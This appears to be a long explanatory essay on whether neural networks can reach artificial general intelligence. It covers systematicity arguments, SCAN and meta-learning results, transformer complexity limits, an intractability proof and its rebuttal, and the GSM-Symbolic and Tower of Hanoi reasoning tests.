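# Neural networks as a route to artificial general intelligence, and whether symbolic or specifiable designs would be safer

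## What are neural networks, symbolic systems and general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine's ability to do most of the tasks that people can do, including tasks that are new to it. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training on data, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. An older tradition, symbolic AI, builds programs from explicit facts and rules. Critics of neural networks often claim both that these networks cannot reach general intelligence, or can do so only wastefully, and that systems built from explicit symbols, written goals or provable limits would be safer.

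### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to the next layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers might learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and whose deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects. The network develops its edge detector during training, without anyone writing it.

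Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is on a given example. The training program uses calculus to compute a gradient for every weight, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with another batch of examples. This method, called gradient descent, depends on the network being a smooth function, in which a small change to a weight makes a small change to the output, so that there is a gradient to follow.

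A language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The right answer is the token that actually comes next, so no one has to label the data. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both stages for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model has 32 billion adjustable numbers. Its developers pretrained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens, many of them from web pages and academic papers, followed by two shorter phases, one on material rich in mathematics and code and the other on long documents.

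The second stage, post-training, used three methods. The team trained the model on example answers with the reasoning written out, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a reward signal (often an automatic check of the answer) strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading commercial system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. In both cases, the developers choose the data, the loss and the rewards, and training on these sets the weights, without anyone writing a goal into the network directly.

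### Facts, rules and inference

A symbolic system has facts, rules, and an inference engine that applies the rules to the facts to reach new facts. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* gives an example from Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense. Given that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile, the engine can conclude that seeing your child would make you smile, and a person can inspect every step of the reasoning.

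A toy lending decision shows the contrast with a network better than a definition does. Suppose a lender works by three lines:

- If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
- If the applicant's debts exceed 40% of yearly income, refuse.
- If neither line above applies, approve.

Ana earns 50,000, owes 15,000 and has missed no payments. Her debts are 30% of her income, so anyone can see that neither refusal applies and the third line approves her.

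Now suppose the lender has lost the rules and kept only the record of past decisions. A network with a single unit can learn from that record. It computes a score

z = b + w₁ × (debt as a share of income) + w₂ × (missed payments)

and turns the score into a probability of approval, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). All three numbers start at zero, so every applicant gets 50%. For a unit of this kind, with the usual loss and a step size of 1, gradient descent adds to each weight the error (right answer minus output) times that weight's input. Ana's file carries the answer "approved", or 1. The error is 0.5, so b rises to 0.5 and w₁ to 0.15, and her probability goes up to 63%. The next file belongs to Ben, whose debts are 60% of his income and whom the lender refused. The unit gives him 64%, which is badly wrong, and the correction takes w₁ down to about −0.24. After two examples the weight on debt already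 has the right sign. Many steps later the numbers might stand at b = 8, w₁ = −20 and w₂ = −9, and with a cut-off at 50% those three numbers make exactly the same decisions as the three lines.

Lowering the debt limit to 35% in the rules means changing one figure, and it is obvious who will be affected. The single unit is almost as easy to read and edit, because its limit is 8 divided by 20, or 0.4, and changing the 8 to a 7 lowers it to 0.35. This becomes difficult in a network with layers and billions of weights, where the 40% limit may not be stored in any one place and the weights that encode it may also affect other decisions. People usually change such a network's behaviour by changing the training data or the rewards, training it again and testing it.

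The two versions also fail in different ways. If the old loan officers had turned down people from one district, and the files included addresses, a network would learn to do the same even though nobody programmed it to. The rule-based version contains only the rules people wrote, but it will refuse an applicant whose "missed payment" was the bank's mistake until someone thinks to add an exception.

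A hybrid (or neurosymbolic) system uses a neural network for part of the work and a symbolic system for the rest. A lender might use a network to read scanned payslips and written rules to decide on the loan. Stockfish, which Scientific American calls the best chess program today, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

Symbolic AI came first and for decades looked more promising than neural networks, as Browning, a philosopher of AI, and LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, recount in an essay for the magazine *Noema*. Rules for mathematics or logic were easy to program, but turning human expertise into rules was slow and expensive, and nobody could write rules for every vague concept in an ambiguous world. Neural networks in the 1960s could not handle non-linear functions. Backpropagation, a way of working out the gradients through many layers, fixed that in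 the 1980s, but training was still unreliable, and later there was too little data and computing power. In 2012 a network trained on graphics cards with ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, easily beat all its competitors. Symbolic methods have trailed in most of the field since, although Scientific American reports a surge of papers from about 2021 on systems that combine the two approaches.

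### What counts as general intelligence

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, for whom intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the total. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does superbly in one fairly complex environment but can do nothing in the others, so it ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Nobody can compute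 the score exactly, because K is uncomputable. But the definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, so it favors neither neural networks nor symbolic systems.

Other definitions compare AI with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its tests from the psychology of human intelligence. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with both at zero for storing new long-term memories. Google DeepMind's researchers had earlier proposed graded levels that separate how well a system does a task from how many tasks it can do, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) adds a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also requires reliability. His 2022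 definition, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), calls for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence".

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter by work: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a different target. A system could match an educated adult on every mental test and still replace few workers, for want of a body, or permission, or a low enough price. Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic measures aside for this sort of reason. The wording can move forecasts by decades, too. In survey results that Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites, experts' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers is 2047, while full automation of labour does not reach even odds until 2116. (François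 Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC puzzles, measures something else again, the efficiency with which a system learns new skills.)

### Has it already arrived?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a February *Nature* article by four academics at the University of California San Diego, argues that it does. Johnson, writing for the university, summarises the argument. General intelligence means breadth across domains with real depth in each. It does not require perfection, mastery of everything or a human-like mind, since no person is perfect or masters everything. The evidence comes in three tiers: ordinary conversation, then expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems, then revolutionary discoveries that few people ever make. On this account, the best language models have passed the first two tiers, and it would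 be odd to require the third of machines when we don't require it of people. The argument also holds that making things up doesn't disqualify the models, since people have false memories and biases.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they grant that models score well on benchmarks, write fluently and have even produced some correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, but they deny that this amounts to general intelligence. They argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, that developers train towards them, and that performance can degrade when conditions shift modestly. They also cite a comparison of how people and models rate news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where evidence was thin, the human raters tended to lower their confidence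 or hold back, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

There is fairly little dispute about what the models do on tests. One disagreement is over whether unreliability disqualifies a system from being generally intelligent, as it would under Marcus's 2022 definition, or is a flaw that general intelligences can have, as Chen and colleagues hold. Another is over whether it matters how a system gets its answers. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the view that the models are generally intelligent to functionalism, the theory that having a mind means functioning in the right way, whatever the machinery.

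The critics appeal to Legg and Hutter as the original standard. That seems fair for breadth and novelty, but it isn't for inner processes, because Legg and Hutter's measure is based only on results. The news-source study supports the critics better than the general point about mechanisms does, because overconfidence in unclear cases is a fault in behaviour and would count against a system under any definition.

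Aguilera Briones tested a similar claim that AGI has arrived against several families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under tests modelled on human psychology or tests of skill learning, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One author chose and scored everything, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement, but it fits the *Nature* exchange well.

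Language models are neural networks, so if Chen and colleagues are right, the claim that neural networks cannot reach AGI is already false. The claim is worth testing only if AGI has the more demanding meaning of competence across most tasks people can do, dependable enough to hold up on new ones.

### Two claims, four positions

Even in that form, the capability claim does not settle the question of safety. The three lending rules are fully transparent but cannot read a payslip. A network might do a lender's whole job and still have learned aims that nobody intended. The answers on capability and safety can be combined in four ways, and people hold at least some of these positions.

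- Both claims could be true. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, comes close to saying so in Scientific American. He thinks the transparency of symbolic AI suits it to military and medical decisions, and that a system able to coordinate neural and symbolic parts in any domain "would be AGI for me". His hope is for a hybrid, though, and he does not say that networks alone must fail.
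- Networks could fall short while explicit designs turn out no safer. It is harder to put a name to this one, but it is coherent: a symbolic machine that did reach general intelligence might pursue a badly written goal very competently.
- Networks could get there, and explicit designs could still be safer. Work on guaranteed safe AI, in which a separate verifier checks a system's outputs against a written safety specification, fits here most naturally. The more capable one expects networks to become, the more such a check seems worth having.
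- Both claims could be false. Browning and LeCun argue that networks can learn to manipulate symbols without having the ability built in, and that critics keep mistaking hurdles for walls (they also deny that scaling up alone will produce human-like intelligence). On whether hybrids would help with the ethical problems of AI, their entire answer is a "no" in brackets.

Most of the public debate is about capability. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would be enough for human-level intelligence, the vast majority said no, according to *Scientific American*. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told *Nature* that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Neither the poll question nor Sutton's remark was about which kind of system would be safer.

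## Is there anything neural networks cannot learn in principle?

If neural networks cannot reach AGI at all, rather than just slowly or at great cost, there should be some ability that people have and no network could acquire. The oldest candidate is the ability to recombine familiar parts by rule. Critics based a case against neural networks on it decades before there were language models.

### The argument from systematicity

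The case dates from 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued against the idea that the mind works as a neural network rather than as a machine that operates on structured symbols. They observe that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they call systematicity. They contrast this with memorising a phrase book. A traveller who had done so might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals generally don't either.

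The next premise is that systematicity needs an explanation and structured symbols supply one. In a grammar where a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, "John" and "the girl" can each fill either noun-phrase position, so anyone who knows the grammar can form both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". On this account, thoughts must have the same kind of structure, so the thoughts these sentences express consist of the same parts in different places.

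The third premise is that networks have no such structure. Suppose one unit stands for John as the lover and another for John as the loved. In the network, these two units are no more related to each other than either is to a unit for "has a handle". Someone could wire a network that handles both sentences, but could just as easily wire one that handles only the first, so it would be a coincidence if a network were systematic.

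Both sides agreed that a network can implement a symbolic machine. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that the symbolic account would then be the right theory of the mind, with the network as its hardware. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* poses a dilemma for network theories, which either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing a symbolic system, in which case they offer no alternative to one. This is a serious problem for a theory of the human mind. But the second half of the dilemma doesn't count against a network reaching AGI, because a network that had learned to manipulate symbols would still be a network, and it would have systematicity.

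The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky went after the third premise. A network can hold structure, he replied, if it represents both the things and the roles they play as vectors (lists of numbers) and combines them by multiplication. A tiny example shows how this works. Let John be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved (1, −1). Multiply each number in John's vector by each number in the lover vector, which gives a grid with two rows. Do the same with the girl and the loved, and add the two grids together. Swapping the roles gives the other sentence:

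- John loves the girl: first row (4, −2), second row (3, 1)
- The girl loves John: first row (4, 2), second row (3, −1)

We find the lover by multiplying each row by the lover vector, adding the products and halving the sum. The first grid gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 and (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, which is the vector for John. The second gives 3 and 1, the vector for the girl. The same vectors and operations produce both sentences, so a network built this way that can produce one can also produce the other.

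*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's 1990 model among several proposed answers to the challenge, and judges it generally unclear whether they answer it. One reason for caution is that a person chose the model's vectors and operations. When a network learns, nobody tells its hidden units (those between input and output) what values to take, as Smolensky had noted in *Proper treatment of connectionism*. Showing that a network can hold structure therefore doesn't show that training would produce it.

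### A network that fails to copy

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) tested whether a network with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units could learn to copy strings of ten binary digits. When he trained it on all 1,024 possible strings, it copied them all. He then trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so it never saw a 1 in the last place. When he tested it on a string of ones, it copied every digit except the last, which it returned as 0. Adults whom Marcus asked informally about a five-digit version consistently copied the last 1.

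The reason is the learning rule. As with the lending weights for Ana and Ben, a weight does not change when its input is 0. The last input digit was always 0, so the weights leading out of it never moved from their random starting values. The right answer for the last output unit was also always 0, so training adjusted the weights into that unit until it produced 0. The other nine output units had learned to copy, but this did not help the last one because the rule adjusts the weights into each output unit independently, which Marcus calls training independence. He tried other learning rates, more hidden units, more layers and different orders of examples, and none of them helped.

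Experience with related tasks didn't help either. Marcus trained a network to copy all ten digits and then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It still could not reverse odd numbers.

A programmer would write the copying task as "for each digit x, output x". The variable x stands for any digit in any position, so the rule covers new cases. The network instead learned ten separate mappings. People seem to use rules over variables all the time in language. For example, someone who has never heard the verb "out-Gorbachev" can still form its past tense, "out-Gorbacheved".

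Marcus shows only that this type of network, with this type of training, does not draw the conclusion that people draw. He grants that the network's answer was a reasonable conclusion from its data, in which the last digit of the answer was always 0. Networks of this kind can often handle new combinations of familiar values. Marcus cites an early network that trained on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, then got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another.

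Some architectures avoid this problem. One design moves along the string and passes each digit through the same connection, which has a weight of 1. It copies odd numbers perfectly because every position uses the same weight. Another design represents the whole input as a single number and passes that number on unchanged. Others have explicit variables and a mechanism that ties each variable to its current value. Marcus accepts that all of these work, but he counts them as implementations of symbol manipulation, so they don't support the theory he was attacking, that the mind can do without symbols.

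Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, also use the same weights at every position, and their attention mechanism lets each position draw on information from the others. Sharing weights removes the specific obstacle in the copying task, though training might still fail to find the rule. A completely new word would still be difficult, except that language models can often build one from familiar pieces.

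### SCAN, and a different way of training

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested more modern networks on a miniature language called SCAN. Its 13 words combine into 20,910 commands, each of which translates into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, four times over. The networks were recurrent, which means they read a command one word at a time into a running summary and then produced the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions and trained almost all of them five times.

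The most important test follows Fodor and Pylyshyn closely. The training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, together with all the simple and combined commands for the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". The networks then had to carry out "jump twice" and every other combination with "jump". The best network for each test did as follows:

| What the networks had to generalise to | Highest accuracy |
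|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| Sequences of 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The network that did best across all the experiments scored only 0.08% on "jump". The networks did better on "turn left". The left-turn action also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so they had plenty of evidence about how it combines with other actions. They had no such evidence for jumping. In the best overall network, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while that of "jump" was not close to anything.

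A fair objection is that a person who hears "jump" already knows it is a verb like "walk", while these networks knew no English. Lake and Baroni tested this by adding some combined "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them, accuracy on the rest was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. So the networks could learn the pattern, but only gradually, whereas a learner who had the rule would get every combination at once. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN, the benchmark used here, does not necessarily measure strong generalisation.

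Other researchers changed the network. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all along a sequence, did better than recurrent ones. But *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the convolutional networks' errors were unsystematic, which suggests they had not fully mastered any of the rules. The recurrent network in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), which handles word order and word meaning separately, did substantially better than other recurrent networks.

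In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), Lake and Baroni changed how a standard transformer was trained, without adding any symbolic parts. Each training exercise had its own randomly generated grammar, a few worked examples in that grammar, and a new instruction to carry out. Because the meanings of words changed between exercises, the network could lower the loss only by working out the meanings from the examples and combining them. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on a new grammar.

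Twenty-five people took the same test. Each studied 14 instructions in nonsense words, whose answers were sequences of coloured circles, and then answered 10 new instructions. People gave the correct answer under the grammar 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network's scores come from sampling its answers, as one samples people's. When the network always gave its top answer, the most systematic of ten training runs got everything right.

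The perfect score is better evidence than the close match with people, because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-style errors into the training answers at about the human rate. A comparison with the same type of transformer trained without the stream of exercises is also better evidence, since that model predicted people's answers far worse. On SCAN, the new training brought error rates below 1% in tests that included the "jump" problem. It did so by swapping the meanings of words of the same type, which requires a little knowledge of the language's structure.

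I would not want to lean on one small artificial language too heavily, but one success is enough to refute a claim of impossibility.

An ordinary network can learn to recombine parts by rule if its training rewards doing so. Researchers can test whether training on ordinary text also teaches language models to do this by giving the models unfamiliar reasoning problems.

### What a transformer can compute

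Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, staying within any margin of error, however small, over the whole range. This guarantees that suitable weights exist but, as Marcus pointed out, not that a network can learn them. In his own experiment, the network trained on all 1,024 strings copied them correctly, so a network of that size could represent copying, but training on the even numbers didn't lead to those weights.

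The theorem also doesn't cover a network of fixed size whose input keeps getting longer, and transformers have limits in this case. A transformer processes all positions of its input at once, layer by layer. A longer input adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows that in one pass, a transformer can solve only problems in the class logspace-uniform TC⁰ if the precision of its internal numbers, in bits, grows with the logarithm of the input length. Problems in this class can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length. "Logspace-uniform" means that a program with very little memory could write out the circuit for each input length.

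Keeping track of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles is probably outside TC⁰. Each shuffle acts on the result of the one before, and nobody knows how to compress the whole series into a fixed number of parallel steps. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that TC⁰ is too small for such problems. The limit is tighter for transformers whose precision stays constant as the input grows. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) places them in AC⁰, a class of circuits that have no majority gates and provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

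*The Parallelism Tradeoff* argues that similar restrictions will likely apply to any massively scaled-up model, transformer or not, because training at that scale depends on highly parallel computation.

However, these limits apply to a single pass. A language model can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and read them back before it answers. For the cups, it could write down the order after every shuffle, so that each pass has only one shuffle to work out. The theory shows how much this adds:

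- With T steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers*, provided its internal vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length.
- With a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits this result to Merrill and Sabharwal.
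- With no bound on the steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains. The written tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its memory tape, and the transformer carries out one step of the machine at a time.

Experiments agree with the theory. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as composing permutations (the cups problem in mathematical form), especially for transformers with few layers. More layers can sometimes replace written steps. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that a transformer can answer questions with nested parts without written steps if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the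 input size.

Chain of thought also weakens another of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments. They held that a Turing machine can get more memory by getting more tape, while a network can get more only by adding units, which changes the machine itself. A transformer that writes down its steps gets more memory without changing any weights, until it runs out of room for text. A critic could well be right that the written tokens are symbols and that the whole arrangement implements a symbolic machine, but this is the half of the dilemma that sets no limit on what networks can learn.

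Like universal approximation, though, the positive results are about weights that exist. They do not show that training finds them.

### A proof that human-like behaviour is unlearnable

An impossibility proof about learning would be much stronger than any of this. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to formally prove that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". This means, roughly, that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no method is practical beyond small cases.

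The proof concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learner can draw as many examples as it likes, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. It must find a program, within a length limit, that picks suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance would. The learner doesn't have to succeed every time. These requirements are so weak that a proof that no learner can meet them efficiently would be striking.

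The proof works by reduction. It shows that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem known to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, we are given examples and told that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which is true. We could do this by running the AI-by-Learning method on the examples and checking whether it found a program that beats chance. AI-by-Learning must therefore be intractable too.

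Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to the assumption that the examples can come from any distribution an efficient program could sample from. The reduction needs this assumption because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any such distribution. But AI-by-Learning is supposed to be about human behaviour, which follows one particular, highly structured distribution. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and photographs have regularities that random dots lack. The proof shows that no efficient learner succeeds on every distribution, which was already well known, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

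Guerzhoy supports this by showing that the same argument would imply that learnable tasks are intractable. Replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, the picture collection from the 2012 breakthrough, leaves the mathematics unchanged, so learning to label those pictures should be intractable, but networks have learned to do it. The argument would also apply to deciding whether a picture is brighter than average grey, which is trivial to learn.

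Defenders of Van Rooij and colleagues could try to close the gap by arguing that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, since people can carry out almost any algorithm. Some algorithms, such as cryptographic hash functions, produce outputs that are very hard to predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper. Learning may be much easier if the data include this working, and without it the task may be unnatural, like asking a learner to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it never sees. He also notes that real learning systems have inductive biases, tendencies to prefer some kinds of solution over others, and that a suitable bias can make a structured problem learnable even when blind search would fail.

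Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as published. He does not claim to have disproved its conclusion, and says that good inductive biases for AGI may never be found. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also not be specific to neural networks, because AI-by-Learning allows any method of learning from examples. It would apply equally to a symbolic system that learned its rules from human behaviour.

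## What do reasoning and novelty tests show about today's systems?

No theorem rules out general reasoning in a neural network, but we can't infer from that how well existing language models reason. Their reasoning is hard to measure because they are trained on so much text that a model may get a question right only because its training data contained the answer, or something very like it. In the two experiments that critics cite most, teams led by Apple researchers tried to get around this by changing familiar problems in controlled ways.

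### School problems with the details changed

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. They turned each question into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled it in 50 times. Anyone who can do the original question should be able to do all 50 versions. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an added remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

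In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The full results cover 25 models. Three that show the range are Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google; GPT-4o, a large commercial model; and o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering.

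| Version of the questions | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 | 87% | 95% | 96% |
| New names and numbers | 79.1% | 94.9% | 92.7% |
| Two extra conditions | 41.8% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| An irrelevant remark | 22.3% | 63.1% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as support for their hypothesis that language models do not reason logically but imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The drop from new names and numbers is the weakest part of this case. It is tiny for GPT-4o, and they accept that it is not statistically significant if one adopts the assumptions of critics who preferred a different test. (21 of the 25 models did do better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, which could mean that some of the originals had leaked into the training data.)

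The effect of the irrelevant remark is much stronger evidence. Adding it lowered even o1-preview's score by almost 19 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight worked versions of the same question without the remark before asking the version that had it. This made little difference to the stronger models they tried.

The row with two extra conditions supports the opposite conclusion, though. Longer problems cut Gemma's score almost in half but left o1-preview's unchanged. If imitation explains the failures on longer problems, then by 2024 at least one model had either stopped imitating or become too good at it for this test to detect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that better training data and later training stages may explain o1's results. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their view that more training data won't help models reason, which they based on fine-tuning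 one small model.

### Puzzles of rising size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. A simulator checked every move in the model's answer.

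Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi (31 moves) almost every time with its reasoning switched on. With eight disks (255 moves), it scored close to zero. Other reasoning models followed the same pattern on all four puzzles. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on small puzzles and did better on medium ones, but both kinds failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Surprisingly, putting the solution method in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, didn't help.

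A sudden collapse is weak evidence against a model on its own, because accuracy can fall steeply even when the model's ability stays the same. Suppose a model gets 99.5% of its moves right and never recovers from an error. It will solve puzzles with six disks 73% of the time, eight disks 28% of the time and ten disks less than 1% of the time. But a constant error rate can't fully explain Claude's results. If Claude solved five disks 95% of the time, a constant error rate would give it about 66% at eight disks. It must have made errors more often on the larger puzzles, even early in the solution.

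The objections came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he credits mostly to the language model Claude Opus, made three main ones:

- Large puzzles need very long answers. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most, and some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
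- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, but the models still got a zero.
- Models that failed to list the moves could write a short program to produce them. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves 15 disks and reports very high accuracy, though he says that he ran too few trials for a firm result.

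Shojaee and colleagues answered these objections in a later version, which dropped the impossible cases and the longest Hanoi puzzles. The impossible cases mattered little, because models were already failing at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 trips. In the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came after about 40. A model that merely stopped early to save space would leave a correct but incomplete list. Lawsen himself notes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. That might explain why they write less, but not why they make wrong moves.

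Shojaee and colleagues reply to the objection about programs that they wanted to test reasoning, and that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data anyway. They compare it to an exam in which students must integrate by hand. This is a fair defence of the experiment but a less convincing argument about AGI, since a person who used a computer to list 32,767 moves would still be considered intelligent. Still, writing a program for a famous puzzle is little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar ones, and the River Crossing result suggests that familiarity matters a lot. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues think this is probably because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

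### The same puzzles with newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles, with the newest model released in late 2025. Performance still collapsed as the puzzles got harder, falling most steeply in the middle of the difficulty range. The strongest models solved harder levels than the others, but on different puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems at every level up to the sixth, while most models failed from the third level on. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, and only DeepSeek solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved the easiest Sudoku, and no model solved a harder one.

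I would treat the Sudoku result with some caution. The checker rejected any answer in the wrong format, and an answer that hit the length limit counted as a collapse, so the scores combine several kinds of failure. But I doubt that formatting explains the whole pattern.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) examined where models make errors in two of Apple's puzzles. They gave the models the solution method, banned outside tools, and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt containing only the rules, the method and the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and fairly evenly spread. A program can fix such errors by asking for each move several times and taking the most common answer.

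In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line must swap sides. The model got most moves right nearly every time, but it got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. Voting doesn't help on those moves, because the wrong answer wins the vote. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces a side, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16.

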